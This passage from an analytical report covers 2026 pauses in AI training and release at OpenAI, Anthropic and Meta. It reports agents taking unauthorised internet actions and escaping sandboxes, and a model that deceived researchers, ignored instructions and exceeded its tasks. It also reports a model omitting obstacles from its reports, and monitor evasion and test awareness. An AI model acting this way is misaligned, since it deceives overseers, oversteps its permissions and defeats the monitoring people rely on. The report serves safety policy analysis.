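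| Anthropic | Announced 30 November | Training of its latest model, and general release of new advanced models | At least six weeks for the training | Still in progress at the end of November |

Anthropic did not choose the first of these. It had at first given its Mythos model only to a few trusted organisations because the model was so good at finding security flaws. NDTV reports that the US government then stopped Anthropic from giving it to foreigners, and lifted the ban on 30 June.

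OpenAI slowed down in August because of the break-in and because of evidence that Astra, its next model, might be able to carry out serious cyberattacks without human help. On 7 August it tightened the rules for all work on Astra, which had played no part in the break-in. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company isolated its training systems more strictly from the internet, tested them with simulated attacks and monitored its models more closely. Other research and product work continued. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) says that the large run restarted on 28 August, while some smaller experiments remained on hold.

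Anthropic paused some training for much the same reason. *Anthropic follows OpenAI in pausing some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company stopped some reinforcement learning after agents in testing environments took unauthorised actions on the internet. *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (Mills and Sabin, 2026) notes that the company had earlier said it wouldn't need to pause if it followed its safety rules. Reuters reported the release of Claude Opus 5.5 three weeks later.

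Meta also delayed a model's release. Its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, mentioned the delay in September while suggesting that the industry as a whole didn't need to slow down, according to ETV Bharat's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (2026).

OpenAI paused training a second time after another escape. Barely a month after the company described its new defences, a research model had used a configuration error to gain limited access to the internet. The pause lasted 11 days, according to the Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. It didn't stop OpenAI from releasing models it had already trained. *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026) mentions that two smaller models, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, came out in the same period.

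OpenAI withheld GPT-6.1 Astra because of problems with the model itself. CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns* quotes the company as saying that the model "didn't quite meet the bar". Gangwar relays a report that it ignored instructions in internal tests, tried to deceive researchers and went beyond its assigned tasks. OpenAI had planned to launch it in October and released a replacement on 17 November, a delay of about two and a half to seven weeks, depending on the intended October date.

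The two Anthropic delays at the end of the table may overlap. According to the filing, the company waited more than a month to improve its defences against theft of the model. *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (ABC News, 2026) covers the 30 November announcement, which came with another essay by Dario Amodei calling on the industry to slow down. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reports that Anthropic also paused the general release of new advanced models.

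These decisions don't match the promises the companies had made. Anthropic no longer promised to pause unless it had a significant lead, but it paused in a close race anyway. A written commitment would still be useful when a company wants to continue, but it isn't clear that either company did. After a break-in, a company faces angry victims and worried officials regardless of its policy. OpenAI also had a commercial reason to hold back GPT-6.1 Astra, because a model that ignores its users' limits is a poor product. These cases don't show how a developer would treat a model that was popular with customers and worried only its safety staff.

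### What the extra time bought

OpenAI used part of an 11-day pause in training in September to have teams of agents try to escape from its systems. According to The Tribune, the agents found previously unknown software flaws, and some agents reached the live internet. OpenAI fixed the flaws before it restarted training. It used its computing power to make its systems safer, and a poorer developer would have struggled to do the same because finding such flaws takes very capable models.

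Outsiders have checked only part of OpenAI's security overhaul. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that the evaluators METR and Redwood Research found several more weaknesses in OpenAI's internal system during a pilot review earlier in the year. One could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from the monitors. OpenAI told the evaluators that it had fixed every flaw affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified this. By late October, OpenAI had told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents.

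OpenAI's newer model behaved more safely than an older one in some tests. OpenAI set up traps, based on the Hugging Face break-in, that gave a model the chance to attack the surrounding security systems instead of doing its assigned task. OpenAI reports that the older GPT-5.6 Sol, without its usual safeguards, attacked them in 56% of tests, and GPT-6 Astra never did. Astra also refused 91.5% of forbidden cyber requests in a set of tests designed to trick it, up from 59% for the older model.

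Later results are less encouraging. The blogger thezvi, in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, quotes OpenAI's safety report on the model that replaced GPT-6.1 Astra. The replacement did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most tests of whether it behaved as intended, but was more likely to leave out known obstacles when it reported on its work. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) notes that OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra partly because of how it told users about the work it had done. The replacement may have been better than GPT-6.1 Astra in this respect, but it was worse than GPT-6 Astra, which was already on sale.

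GPT-6.2 Astra was also better than GPT-6 Astra at evading monitors in some tests, and it showed more signs of detecting when it was being tested. That makes good test results harder to trust. This includes the clean result in the traps, since thezvi describes GPT-6 Astra as already highly aware of being tested. A few extra weeks can be enough to repair a leaky system, but they don't seem to have solved these problems.

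### What the slowdowns cost

Investigating the Hugging Face break-in was cheap for a company of OpenAI's size. Experts told Fortune (2026) that the computing probably cost between $4 million and $15 million. The upper estimate is 0.15% of a $10 billion budget and 15% of a $100 million one.

OpenAI estimates that its new monitoring system adds about 20% to the cost of running the models it watches, compared with the 1% that Anthropic reported for its misuse filter. At that rate, a developer that spends $2 billion a year running monitored models would pay another $400 million. A small developer would pay the same percentage, but the rule applies only to very capable models. In August, OpenAI required monitoring whenever models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol were trained or tested with tools, and whenever Astra was used with tools. By November, it was monitoring its frontier models in most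 settings inside and outside the company, according to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026). A less advanced developer following the same rule would pay nothing until its own models were capable enough to be covered.

The delays are harder to quantify. A spokesperson told Fortune (2026) that Astra's release had slipped by "a certain number of weeks". OpenAI's new requirements include a safety review before each stage of a model's development. In November, the company acknowledged that these requirements slow the pace of releases, so the slowdown continued after training resumed.

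If a developer stopped all its work while its rivals continued, an 11-day pause would use up 22% of the median seven-week lead, a two-week pause 29%, and a six-week pause 86%. A six-week pause would use up only about 20% of the average seven-month lead over Chinese models. A frontier developer could therefore pause several times without falling behind Chinese developers, but it could lose first place to one of its closest rivals after a single long pause.

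OpenAI remained a leading developer in the months after its pauses. GPT-6 Astra, which it had delayed, topped Epoch AI's index in September. In November, OpenAI said that GPT-6.2 Astra beat Anthropic's most powerful Fable model on a test of professional work at a fraction of the cost, according to Bloomberg. This is the company's own claim about a single test, but it suggests that the two were still close competitors after both had slowed down.

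Investors didn't abandon either company. Anthropic told buyers about its training delay and still raised $81 billion on 19 November, in the largest stock market debut on record. OpenAI was seeking money at a valuation of $1.25 trillion. Anthropic's filing warned that pauses could delay its revenue and leave it behind competitors. But Hindustan Times counts about 94 pages of risk warnings in the filing, and a company preparing to sell shares has legal reasons to mention everything that might go wrong.

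This is thin evidence that a leader can be careful and stay ahead. It covers two companies over five months, and almost everything known about what they stopped, and for how long, comes from the companies themselves. A delay can also hurt a company that keeps first place. Without the delay, OpenAI might have released Astra in early August and stayed in front for several weeks longer.

The two companies also slowed down at nearly the same time, which would have kept either from falling behind the other. The timing fits Fudenberg and Koh's idea that each firm holds back when it expects its rival to do the same. A simpler explanation is that both had just discovered that their agents were breaking into other people's computers.

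Anthropic's latest delay will be a harder test because OpenAI had resumed training its most capable models two months before the delay began and had released a new one two weeks before. The delay will last at least six weeks, until 11 January 2027 at the earliest.
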